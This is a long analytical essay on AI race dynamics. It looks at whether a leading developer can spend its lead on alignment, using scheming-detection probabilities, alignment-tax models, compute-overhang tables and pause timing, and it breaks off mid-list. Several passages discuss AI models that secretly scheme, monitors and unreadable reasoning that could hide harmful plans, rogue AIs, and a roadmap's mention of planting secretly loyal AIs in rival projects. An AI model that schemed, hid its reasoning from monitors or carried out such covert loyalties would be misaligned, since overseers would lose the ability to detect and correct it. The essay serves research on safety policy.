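Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important alignment work is hard to check. Eventually someone has to combine the evidence and estimate the chance that the next AI system is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to test weaker models or use artificial situations, then judge how well the results apply to a powerful AI in a real situation.

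Their judgement could be badly wrong even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or use arguments that no human can follow. It can produce far more work than people have time to review.

The mistakes may also be connected. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, then sees ten studies that find no sign of it. Each study would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss one is about six in a million, so the developer can almost rule scheming out. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, none of the studies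 would detect scheming. After ten studies that find nothing, the chance of scheming is then still about 1.2%. Using extra time to run another thousand studies based on the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. The correction took decades, but the mistake didn't endanger anyone. A shared mistake about alignment could be far more dangerous, because researchers might discover it by releasing a misaligned superintelligence.

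A leader can keep pausing for as long as its lead allows if researchers know they haven't solved alignment. But if they wrongly think they have solved it, the leader will end the pause and may build a dangerous system with more confidence than if it had never paused.

There are two main replies. Carlsmith's *can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using AI for the experiments that are easier to check, including experiments on how to evaluate AI work. Progress on these could then help with research that is harder to check. Anthropic's essay and Aschenbrenner's both favour going one step at a time, with systems at about human level helping to align the next generation.

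Both replies work only if methods for checking AI improve as quickly as the AI itself. Bowkis and colleagues think this might be possible, for example by splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones or by having two AIs debate it. But some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods don't handle correlated mistakes well.

### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei said two things had convinced him that companies must slow down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly it could behave. He wrote that companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports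 that he would also use the time to make companies run more carefully, understand what happens inside models and test them more thoroughly.

The quality of current models is a good reason to think a year of research is worth more now than in 2023, but we can't infer from it how many years the work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei went further and said that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". He still opposed a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts the claim about risk more than he argues for it. It agrees that, in practice, careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects.

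In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

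The dispute is largely about *N*, the number of months of safety work that developers need. Suppose they would have 6 months without a slowdown and 24 with one, and that the uncertainty about *N* has the same spread as in the earlier examples. The slowdown then raises the chance of success from 14% to 61% if the median for *N* is 18 months, and from about 0.1% to 5% if the median is ten years. Amodei's proposal looks very good in the first case and inadequate in the second.

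A policy can also delay AI progress by much less time than the pause it requires. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland's team estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But they estimate that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Their model may underestimate that delay slightly, but it would still be much shorter than six weeks.

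### Promising safety by a deadline

Governments might want to promise that AI development will stay below a certain level of danger and won't be delayed by more than a year. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing that safety research is productive enough.

His scenario limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month across three companies. This is a fairly loose limit, since a month at that level carries a 4.8% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, using the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's estimated yield, and reaching the limit takes about 17 months.

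The developer has 30 months, because the takeoff takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12. This seems like enough time for the work, but the work would take twice as long if the yield were half Gan's estimate.

| Safety yield, compared with Gan's | Minimum time to meet the limit | Minimum delay beyond an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 9 months | None |
| The same | 17 months | None |
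| Three-quarters | 23 months | 5 months |
| Half | 34 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 69 months | 51 months |

These times are the shortest possible because they leave no computing power to develop the AI. With a 12-month deadline, no plan can meet the limit if the yield is below 57% of Gan's estimate. A two-year delay would reduce that minimum to 41%, and a ten-year delay to about 12%. A longer delay therefore protects people against a wider range of low yields, as well as giving researchers more time.

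Gan also gives a plan that would work if the yield is at least 69% of his estimate. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times the computing power it would originally have had at the same stage, so it needs only an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. At 69% of Gan's yield, the chance of catastrophe under this plan is 8%.

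If extra time turns out to improve safety too little, a government that promised both a limit on danger and a deadline has to break one of those promises. It can either delay longer or accept more danger. A leader with a fixed lead faces the same choice, but could lose its lead by delaying longer.

### What would settle the question

Some supporters of a controlled takeoff have been trying to survey researchers they respect about how likely alignment is to succeed after one, two, five and ten years of delay. The answers could show whether experts disagree about the value of the first year or only about later ones. But they would still be opinions about a kind of system that nobody has built.

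An experiment could provide better evidence if the organisers already knew the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team uses AI to help find them. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, to test whether AI helps non-experts reach the right conclusions.

These experiments could test how much extra time helps by giving similar teams a week, a month or six months, and by varying the AI models they can use. Suppose teams find 60% of the hidden errors in a week, 80% in a month and 95% in six months. If this pattern continued as the AI producing the errors became more capable than the people checking it, that would be strong evidence that a longer lead could make AI safer. If teams found only 60% however long they worked, a leader would need better ways to check AI before a longer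 pause could help much.

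## What safety costs a leader, and whether it can pay

A leader that learns how to build safe AI still has to use the method, and if the method slows it down, a careless rival may overtake it. The alignment tax has four parts, which use up a lead in different ways.

| Part of the tax | Example | When the leader pays |
|---|---|---|
| One-off delay | Three months of tests before training the next model | Once |
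| Running compute | Chips that run AI monitors instead of research | Every month |
| Lost performance | A model that reasons less well after safety training | Every month that the model helps with research |
| Forgone methods | Refusing to build models whose reasoning people can't read | Every month, and more as rivals improve the method |

A single safety measure can burden a leader in several of these ways. Monitoring AI agents uses chips, and it also slows the agents down if they have to wait for a person's approval. In the AI 2040 alignment roadmap, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen expect that beyond some level of capability, restrictions on an untrusted AI will either stop working or become too burdensome for the work the AI does. Even before that point, a company may have to hold its AIs back until people understand the AIs' research well enough to check it.

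### A delay or a slower pace

If a leader is six months ahead of its rival and safety work delays it by three months, its lead shrinks to three months. If both then move at the same pace, the leader finishes the takeoff three months ahead, however long the takeoff lasts.

If safety instead slows the leader's progress by 20%, the leader needs five months to make the progress its rival makes in four, so its lead keeps shrinking.

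| Remaining takeoff at full speed | Final lead after a three-month delay | Final lead with 20% slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 18 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | None |
| 60 months | 3 months | The leader finishes 9 months behind |

If the lead is *L* months and the remaining takeoff would last *T* months at full speed, the leader can give up at most *L*/(*L* + *T*) of its speed and still finish first. A six-month lead would allow a slowdown of 50% in a six-month takeoff, 25% in an 18-month takeoff, and 9% in a five-year takeoff. A seven-week lead, the median time recent models have stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, would allow a slowdown of about 8% in an 18-month takeoff.

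A leader in a gradual takeoff could save money and time by applying ongoing safety measures only once its models become dangerous. If the 20% slowdown applied only to the last six months' worth of progress, the leader would lose 1.5 months of its lead, even in a five-year takeoff. But it would have to know when that final period was about to begin.

The calculation also assumes that the rival makes all its own discoveries. A rival that mostly learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. In the earlier example of a rival that needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag, a 20% slowdown would shrink the gap from 6 points to 4.5, where it would stay. A continuing slowdown is therefore most dangerous when rivals can advance without the leader's help.

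### What safety training costs today's models

Lost performance is the best-measured drawback of making AI safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem back to image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist manipulated inputs. The survey also describes a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. The study found that this training made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

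Newer models reason at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers teach such a model to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning. They then gave the model three sets of maths and science problems and 1,000 harmful questions.

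| Stage of training | Average accuracy on the problems | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning problems than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about a third of the gain from that training, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

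The safety training was done once and took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, but the loss of accuracy would affect everything the model did afterwards.

The loss varied a lot. With SafeChain, a second model lost only 1 percentage point on the science test, or two questions out of 198, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third model lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so a developer can give up capability without making its model safer.

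To Huang and colleagues, the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from the training data. Developers often use safety examples written by people or another model, which may not match how the model being trained normally reasons. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models lost more reasoning ability when the mismatch was worse. Rewriting the examples to fit the model improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary training by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and 21.2% with another dataset, and the models stayed about as safe.

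*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves. Its method is designed to bring the tax to zero by selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding the model based on several automatic checks. The AI agents in the previous section also found fixes for ten kinds of bad behaviour without clearly damaging the model's general abilities.

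These results are encouraging about how quickly a safety tax can fall once researchers work on it. But they mostly measure the tax from training fairly small models to refuse harmful questions. One question in Huang and colleagues' study asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. Keeping control of an AI that is smarter than its developers is a very different problem, and a leader can't learn from these experiments how large the tax for that will be.

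### Chips for safety and readable reasoning

Gan assumes that 5% of computing power goes to safety research, a figure not measured at any real company. We can still use his equations to see what a single developer with no rivals might give up by devoting a bigger share to safety. If it raised that share to 25%, safety learning would be about 1.6 times as fast. The extra computing power could come from chips that serve customers or from those used for capability research.

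| Where the extra chips come from | Delay to an 18-month takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| No extra chips | None | 75% |
| Customers, whose share falls from 45% to 25% | None | 46% |
| Capability research, whose share falls from 50% to 30% | 3 months | 36% |

A leader six months ahead would have time for either option. Even halving the capability research share would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because Gan assumes diminishing returns to computing power and because the developer's supply of chips keeps growing.

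Taking chips from customers would remove almost half the computing power that earns the developer money, although the table shows no delay from doing so. Gan's developer doubles its computing power every six months regardless of its income, whereas a real company might have to buy fewer chips if its revenue fell. If the lost revenue stretched the doubling time to eight months, the developer would finish about two months late. A company that funds safety out of revenue may therefore also lose part of its lead.

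To keep a model's reasoning readable, so that people can check it for harmful plans, developers mainly have to forgo other methods. They might get better results by letting models reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Experiments on today's models can't settle how much performance developers would give up, because that depends on how much better the unreadable method turns out to be.

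*AI 2027* uses invented figures to illustrate how much safety could slow a leader. The readable Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress 20-fold, while Agent-4 speeds it up 70-fold. Even counting the growth in computing power, a developer using Safer-1 advances less than a third as fast overall as one using Agent-4. A rival with a model like Agent-4 could make up a two-month lead in under three months.

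The roadmap's default assumption is that leading models will already use unreadable reasoning by the time AI greatly speeds up research. But it also describes readable reasoning as the most promising alternative if the usual ways of testing for secret plans fail. In that case, a leader might have to give up the unreadable reasoning that its best models depend on.

### One payer or many

How large a tax is tolerable depends on which developers have to accept it. Byrnes points out that with one leader in a fast takeoff, some developers will accept the tax and others won't, so the aim is for one that accepts it to win. The tax has to be low enough for that developer to stay ahead. With many developers in a slow takeoff, it has to be low enough for all of them to accept.

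Byrnes thinks developers might all agree to 1% more training time. They have reasons to want safe AI, such as legal liability, their reputations and employees who worry about their children. He is much less hopeful about a safety method that needs 100 times as much computing power and three extra years of testing.

Suppose any developer, including a single leader, has a 90% chance of accepting a small tax and a 50% chance of accepting a large one. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them accept falls to 59% for the small tax and 3% for the large one. This drop matters most if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If alignment is easy, almost every developer should be willing to accept the tax.

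Having many developers also adds delay, because they all have to agree on a method, whereas a single leader has to persuade only its own management. Byrnes warns that even after someone finds a good method, it could take years or decades for everyone to accept that it works and is in their interest.

### When the tax stays high after the handoff

A leader that hands its research over to aligned AIs still has rivals. If the leader offers them an alignment solution that is easy to adopt and they accept it, the world ends up with many aligned AIs. If the solution is hard to adopt and they decline it, their AIs will very likely go rogue, according to the roadmap. The leader then has three options.

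The leader can try to stay ahead of everyone, but the tax would keep slowing its AIs and not its rivals'. If it had one month of lead left at the handoff, a 20% slowdown would let an independent rival catch up in five months, and a 50% slowdown in two. The leader might also win the race to improve AI software, then face another race in nanotechnology or some other fast-moving industry. According to the roadmap, a leader with too high a tax could lose at that stage.

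The second option is regulation. The government could prevent anyone else from building powerful AI, or require everyone to use the expensive solution. Requiring it of everyone could make even a high tax manageable, because nobody would fall behind by complying, but the law would have to cover foreign developers too.

Finally, the leader could stop its rivals by force or deception. The roadmap mentions hacking, planting AIs with secret loyalties in other projects, and taking over the world with superhuman persuasion or an army. A high tax therefore makes a single leader more useful for avoiding an AI takeover, but also gives that leader more reason to seize power.

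The roadmap also considers copying human brains into computers, so that people could work as fast as AIs and trustworthy AI would not be needed. It guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and a massive effort that might cost trillions of dollars. It calls the idea almost hopeless for a company that has only the time its own lead gives it.

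### Requiring every lab to spend more

Governments could try to make the tax equal by requiring labs to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. Gan tests this with three racing labs.

| Safety share at every lab | Share the labs choose for capability research | Catastrophe probability in a race | Catastrophe probability if a common rule also sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
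| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much computing power for safety lowers the risk by only about 21 percentage points, partly because the labs then race faster. They also race faster when safety research becomes more productive.

The faster race accounts for only some of the remaining risk. By Gan's equations, a 25% safety share would lower the risk to about 46% if the labs kept their research share at 50%, so racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% exists because the labs' original pace was already far too fast, and a rule about safety spending doesn't change that pace.

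The model may overestimate how much labs would speed up. Its labs put a quarter of their chips into safety and three-quarters into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. Gan's labs can do this because they don't value revenue earned along the way. Real companies need revenue to cover their expenses, so they would probably keep serving customers and speed up less.

### Able to pay, but willing?

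A leader with a long enough lead to work on safety won't necessarily use it that way. Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI companies have told him they assume China's Communist Party has probably already got into their systems. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, measures that might keep spies out would slow the companies down against competitors. This account is second-hand, but it is a bad sign for other safety work, because security at least protects a company's own secrets, whereas much of the benefit of alignment goes to everyone else.

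Gan's assumptions about the prize for winning give a rough idea of when a selfish leader would spend time on safety. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other. It has about a 44% chance of winning the prize, which falls to 39% if it spends three months on safety. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps something whether or not it wins, and the prize is worth three times that amount. Including the loss from waiting, the three months are worthwhile for the leader if they raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 8% of its current value. If the risk of catastrophe is 75%, this means lowering it to about 73%.

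But if the leader thinks the risk is below about 8%, it won't spend the three months, even if doing so would remove the danger completely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, which is close to that threshold. So two leaders with the same lead and equally good safety methods could make opposite choices because they disagree slightly about the risk. A leader that also counted the harm to everyone else would spend the three months even if it thought the risk was much lower.

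The size of the prize also strongly affects the risk. If the prize made up a quarter of what Gan's three racing labs have at stake, instead of half, they would put 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall to 49%. At three-quarters, they would raise that share to 95%, and the risk would reach 81%. Investors who value a company mainly for its chance to dominate the market therefore give it a reason to skimp on safety, even if they never ask it to.

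Success could make this pressure stronger or weaker. Executives of a trillion-dollar company may fight hard to protect 10% of its budget, but investors who have already made a fortune may care less about making slightly more. A gradual takeoff also leaves more time for accidents that frighten customers, and paying for safety could then help the company keep its revenue. A company's willingness to slow down can also depend on whether it has enough of a lead to do so. Anthropic, for example, no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

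A company could show that it is willing to give up revenue for safety by holding back a finished model while a rival sells one like it, or by moving chips from paying customers to safety research. Investors could measure how much money either choice cost. If they kept funding the company afterwards, it could probably make the same choice again. If they replaced its chief executive or moved their money to a rival, the company might not be able to use even a long lead for safety.

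## Does a pause store up a faster jump later?

A leader that stops development to work on safety may face another risk, a sudden jump in capabilities when it resumes. During the pause, manufacturers keep making better chips, researchers keep publishing methods, and companies keep collecting data. People call this unused potential an overhang. When the pause ends, the leader can use all of it at once. Its next model could be far more capable than any that researchers have tested, and progress could be so fast that they have little time to study each new system.

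### Chips, methods and untapped models

The size of a hardware overhang depends on whether companies keep buying chips during a pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing performance a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget can buy 32% more performance after a one-year pause. If it also keeps building data centres, the overhang is much bigger. Gan assumes that a lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year.

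An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has yet used in a large model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that a year of algorithmic improvements has about the same effect as 3.5 times the computing power. A developer that also had four times as many chips could train its next model as if it had 14 times its original computing power. But the paper assumes that researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. A pause that stops those experiments would therefore store up few new methods, while one that stops only large training runs could store up most of a year's worth.

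The third kind of overhang is ability that people haven't yet drawn out of existing models. A model often gives better answers if it can try many ideas and check its own work, and better chips make this cheaper. People can draw out this ability during the pause, which makes waiting more dangerous but leaves less for a jump afterwards. A podcast guest quoted in Tom Reed's 2026 summary finds this overhang reassuring for the economy, because he thinks people could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones.

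### Why Belrose thought a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, who co-wrote "AI is easy to control", set out the worry in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers make AI safer by testing it, finding mistakes and fixing them. During a pause, they can test their ideas only on existing models.
2. Governments would probably allow chip development to continue, because chips have so many other uses. At the historical rate, hardware would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty.
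3. Once the pause ended, developers could use the better hardware immediately, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this.
4. Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Political pressure might also make governments lift it quickly.

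Belrose points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI to study, and she thinks their theoretical work achieved little. That was a good reason not to pause AI development in 2020, but it is a weaker one now that researchers have much stronger models to study.

The hardware argument doesn't depend on the date, but it does depend on how much safety research could achieve. Belrose puts the risk of extinction at only about 1%, so in her view a pause could easily add more danger than it removes. Someone who thinks the risk is 75% might accept a faster restart in return for a year of research. (She also opposes a successful worldwide pause, because she thinks enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.)

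### Have other technologies jumped after a halt?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples of overhang in several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. To qualify, a technology had to be improving steadily until something external, such as a law or a war, stopped it. Its main input then had to keep improving during the halt and drive a rapid return to the old trend afterwards.

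The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engines kept improving, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Two years of extremely fast progress followed, although the record didn't quite get back to its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suspects that someone would have tried a jet engine sooner if the technology had mattered more.

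The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also slowed down as old designs reached their limits, then sped up when physicists found new ones. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. People who want looser rules for nuclear power hope to return to the costs of the 1960s, but don't expect the far lower costs that the decade's trend would predict for today.

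Heninger found no good example of an overhang and concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace. He suggested three reasons:

- Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.
- A ban makes investors and talented people leave the field, and they may not return quickly.
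- AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a ban would also slow chip development.

His study is good evidence that a jump isn't inevitable, but these reasons apply mainly to long bans on a whole industry. If one company stops training for six months while its rivals carry on, investors have little reason to abandon AI, and the company may keep buying chips to serve its customers. The study also can't show how often a jump follows under the right conditions, because few technologies have gone through an external halt that later ended completely while their main input kept improving. The land speed record came closest to meeting those conditions, and it did jump.

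### Repeating the plan or moving faster

A developer with more chips doesn't have to move faster. As in Gan's plan for meeting a safety deadline, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, because its computing power has quadrupled. It can use the rest for safety or for customers.

If the lab keeps half its chips on capability research, it gets a jump later. The last column of the table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how long his 18-month takeoff would then last, assuming no progress in algorithms during the pause.

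| Length of pause | Computing power compared with the start | Research share needed to repeat the planned path | Takeoff after the pause if the research share stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 50% | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 25% | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 12.5% | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 3.1% | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 0.8% | 3.6 months |

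For a 12-month pause near the start of the takeoff, what the lab does afterwards matters less than the pause itself. In Gan's model, a pause with extra safety research lowers the risk from 75% to about 20% if the lab then puts half its chips back into capability research. If the lab instead repeats its planned path and gives the spare chips to customers, the risk is 15%. Putting all its chips into safety during the pause, and its spare chips into safety afterwards, could lower the risk to 2%.

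That last plan gives customers nothing for 30 months. By Gan's measure, they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. In another plan, the lab waits 7.5 months, then puts 21% of its chips into capability research, 40% into safety and 39% into serving customers. Customers lose only about 4% over five years, and the risk is 8%.

A faster restart does little damage in Gan's model because he assumes that moving to a stronger AI is equally dangerous at any speed. Moving faster also means spending less time with each dangerous AI. But the overhang worry is that a hurried step is more dangerous, since researchers have less time to check the new AI. The next table uses Gan's equations to compare his assumption with one in which taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as dangerous. In both cases, the lab pauses for the first 12 months and then keeps half its chips on capability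 research.

| | Catastrophe probability if speed doesn't affect the danger of a step | If a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing | 70% | 78% |
| Safety research works as well as Gan estimates | 20% | 24% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75%. So a pause can backfire as Belrose feared, but in this example only if researchers learn very little during it. If they learn as much as Gan estimates, the faster restart cancels only a small part of the benefit. It would cancel more if the link between speed and danger were much stronger.

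### When only the leader pauses

If a leader pauses alone, its rivals use new chips and methods as they arrive. The leader builds up an overhang, but the world as a whole stores up less unused potential than it would if everyone paused. By the time the leader resumes, people may already have experience with a rival's more advanced models.

The obvious drawback of a pause is that rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes the objection that if America pauses and China doesn't, America ends up where it started but with China closer behind. That objection leaves out whatever America learned about safety during the pause. The essay also warns that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so poor enforcement would hurt them most.

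Once rivals have caught up, a leader may feel it has to use its stored-up chips to get ahead again. How much it needs to hurry depends on how well its rivals can do research without copying it. In Gan's main example, a rival needs 12 months to catch up. After that, the rival can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research moves at about a quarter of the leader's planned pace, so the leader could put its spare chips into safety and still pull ahead.

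A rival that started six months behind with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. By then, the leader would need 30% of its chips to repeat its planned path. If the rival kept half its chips on capability research, it would advance almost 30% faster than the leader. The leader would have to use some of its spare chips to speed up or let the rival take the lead.

### When everyone pauses

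A mutual pause solves this problem while it lasts, but the overhang builds up on both sides because neither is using it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarises the philosopher's concern that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the dangerous level, ready to race when it ends.

The growing stock of chips also makes cheating more attractive during the pause. If both countries pause when one is six months behind, their capabilities don't change, but the longer the lagging country waits, the more chips it has for a secret project. Gan calculates how long such a project would need to reach the leader's level.

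| When the country behind starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months |
| After 6 months | 10.3 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the rival's project and restart its own within that time. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project is fast enough at first but too slow after a year. By month 24, deterring the rival takes about twice as much monitoring as at the start, because the leader has less than half as much time to respond.

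The cost of monitoring could eventually make the deal not worth keeping. In Gan's illustrative example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost would extend this to about 32 months, while a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would instead extend it to about 25. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the deal would be worth keeping for only about 11 months. Gan chose the values that each country places on winning and on avoiding a catastrophe, so these figures aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. But a five-year pause, like the one in Plan A, would need much cheaper monitoring than in his example or much slower growth in computing power.

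The example also assumes that overtaking the leader gives a rival a strategic advantage. In the model, a rival that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes a leader that does nothing until the pause ends. But the leader then uses its stored-up chips to finish the takeoff in under four months, before the rival does. So the overhang gives a country a reason to cheat, but it also helps the other country recover.

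If neither country cheats, Gan finds that a 12-month mutual pause lowers the global risk from 80% to 27%. The leader could lower it to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months. The main benefit of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7%. These figures apply if all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 94% with the leader's 12-month pause and 79% with the 24-month mutual pause.

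### Making the restart less sudden

Limiting the growth of computing power would reduce the overhang directly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, nations in Plan A cap growth at one doubling a year using tradable permits for computing power. If computing power itself grew at that rate in Gan's example, a country that cheated after 24 months would need at least 8.6 months to catch up, instead of 5.7.

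Such a limit could also slow AI progress without stopping it. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do. In its illustrative slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff, and a limit on chips might not prevent that kind of takeoff. Slower growth in computing power would also leave a lab with fewer spare chips for safety after a pause.

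Governments could instead let labs advance slowly, so that researchers can study stronger models as they appear. Gan reports an example from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) in which labs must reserve 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. This still leaves an overhang, because labs could later take back the reserved chips. By Gan's equations, raising the share for capability research from 5% to 50% would immediately make that research about three times as fast, so a slowdown needs to end gradually too.

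In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Fewer chips would accumulate during a short pause, and researchers would have AGI to study. But they would have little time if alignment takes years, and a much more dangerous model would already exist during the pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

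Belrose is right that even a gradual restart requires faster growth than usual if governments want to get back to the original trend. Suppose computing power normally doubles every six months and they pause its use for two years. If they spread the return over the next two years, the amount that labs may use for capability research has to double every three months. If they spread it over ten years instead, the amount has to double every five months, only slightly faster than usual.

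They could also decide never to return to the old trend. Labs would then follow their planned path but stay two years behind schedule, using a smaller share of their chips. This avoids the jump, but someone has to stop labs from using the other chips for capability research. That becomes harder the longer the pause lasts. After 36 months, a lab would need only 0.8% of its chips to advance at its original full speed, and inspectors might easily miss a project that small.

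## How a leader could tell when to spend its lead

A leader can spend its lead only once, so it has to choose which model to stop at. If it stops too early, it spends months studying models too weak to show the problems that matter. If it stops too late, people have already been exposed to dangerous models and may have lost control of one.

The right time for a leader to spend its lead depends on how dangerous the next model will be, how long rivals would need to catch up, and whether they plan to stop too. The leader has to estimate all three and could be wrong about any of them.

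Suppose a leader is deciding whether to train one more generation of AI before it pauses. If the next generation would be safe, pausing now wastes part of the lead and raises the eventual risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If it would be dangerous, training it raises the risk by 45 points. The leader should pause if it sees more than a 10% chance of danger, even though the next generation will probably be safe. With a longer lead, pausing too early might add only 1 point of risk, which lowers the threshold to about 2%. With a very short lead, it might add 30 points, which raises the threshold to 40%.

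### The roadmap's pause point

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Greenblatt and Larsen, proposes a default plan for a responsible leader. The company keeps advancing until its AI would be capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if developers could align it and improve a few narrow skills. The company then stops increasing its models' general capabilities and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy enough for the handoff, saving the rest for after the handoff.

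Waiting until then makes each month of the pause more productive and lets researchers study models closer to the ones they will have to trust. Going further would make the AI harder to control and isn't necessary for the handoff. The plan assumes that the risk before the pause is fairly low, because the company can control its weaker models even if they are misaligned.

Greenblatt and Larsen would change the timing in some situations. They give these reasons to stop earlier:

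- The company can't control its models all the way to the pause point. With only a few months of lead, though, they would usually accept some of this risk to save time for the handoff.
- The lead is unusually long, so the company can afford an extra pause before the main one.
- Rivals depend on models and methods that leak from the leader, so slowing down early costs little.

They also give reasons to continue past the default point:

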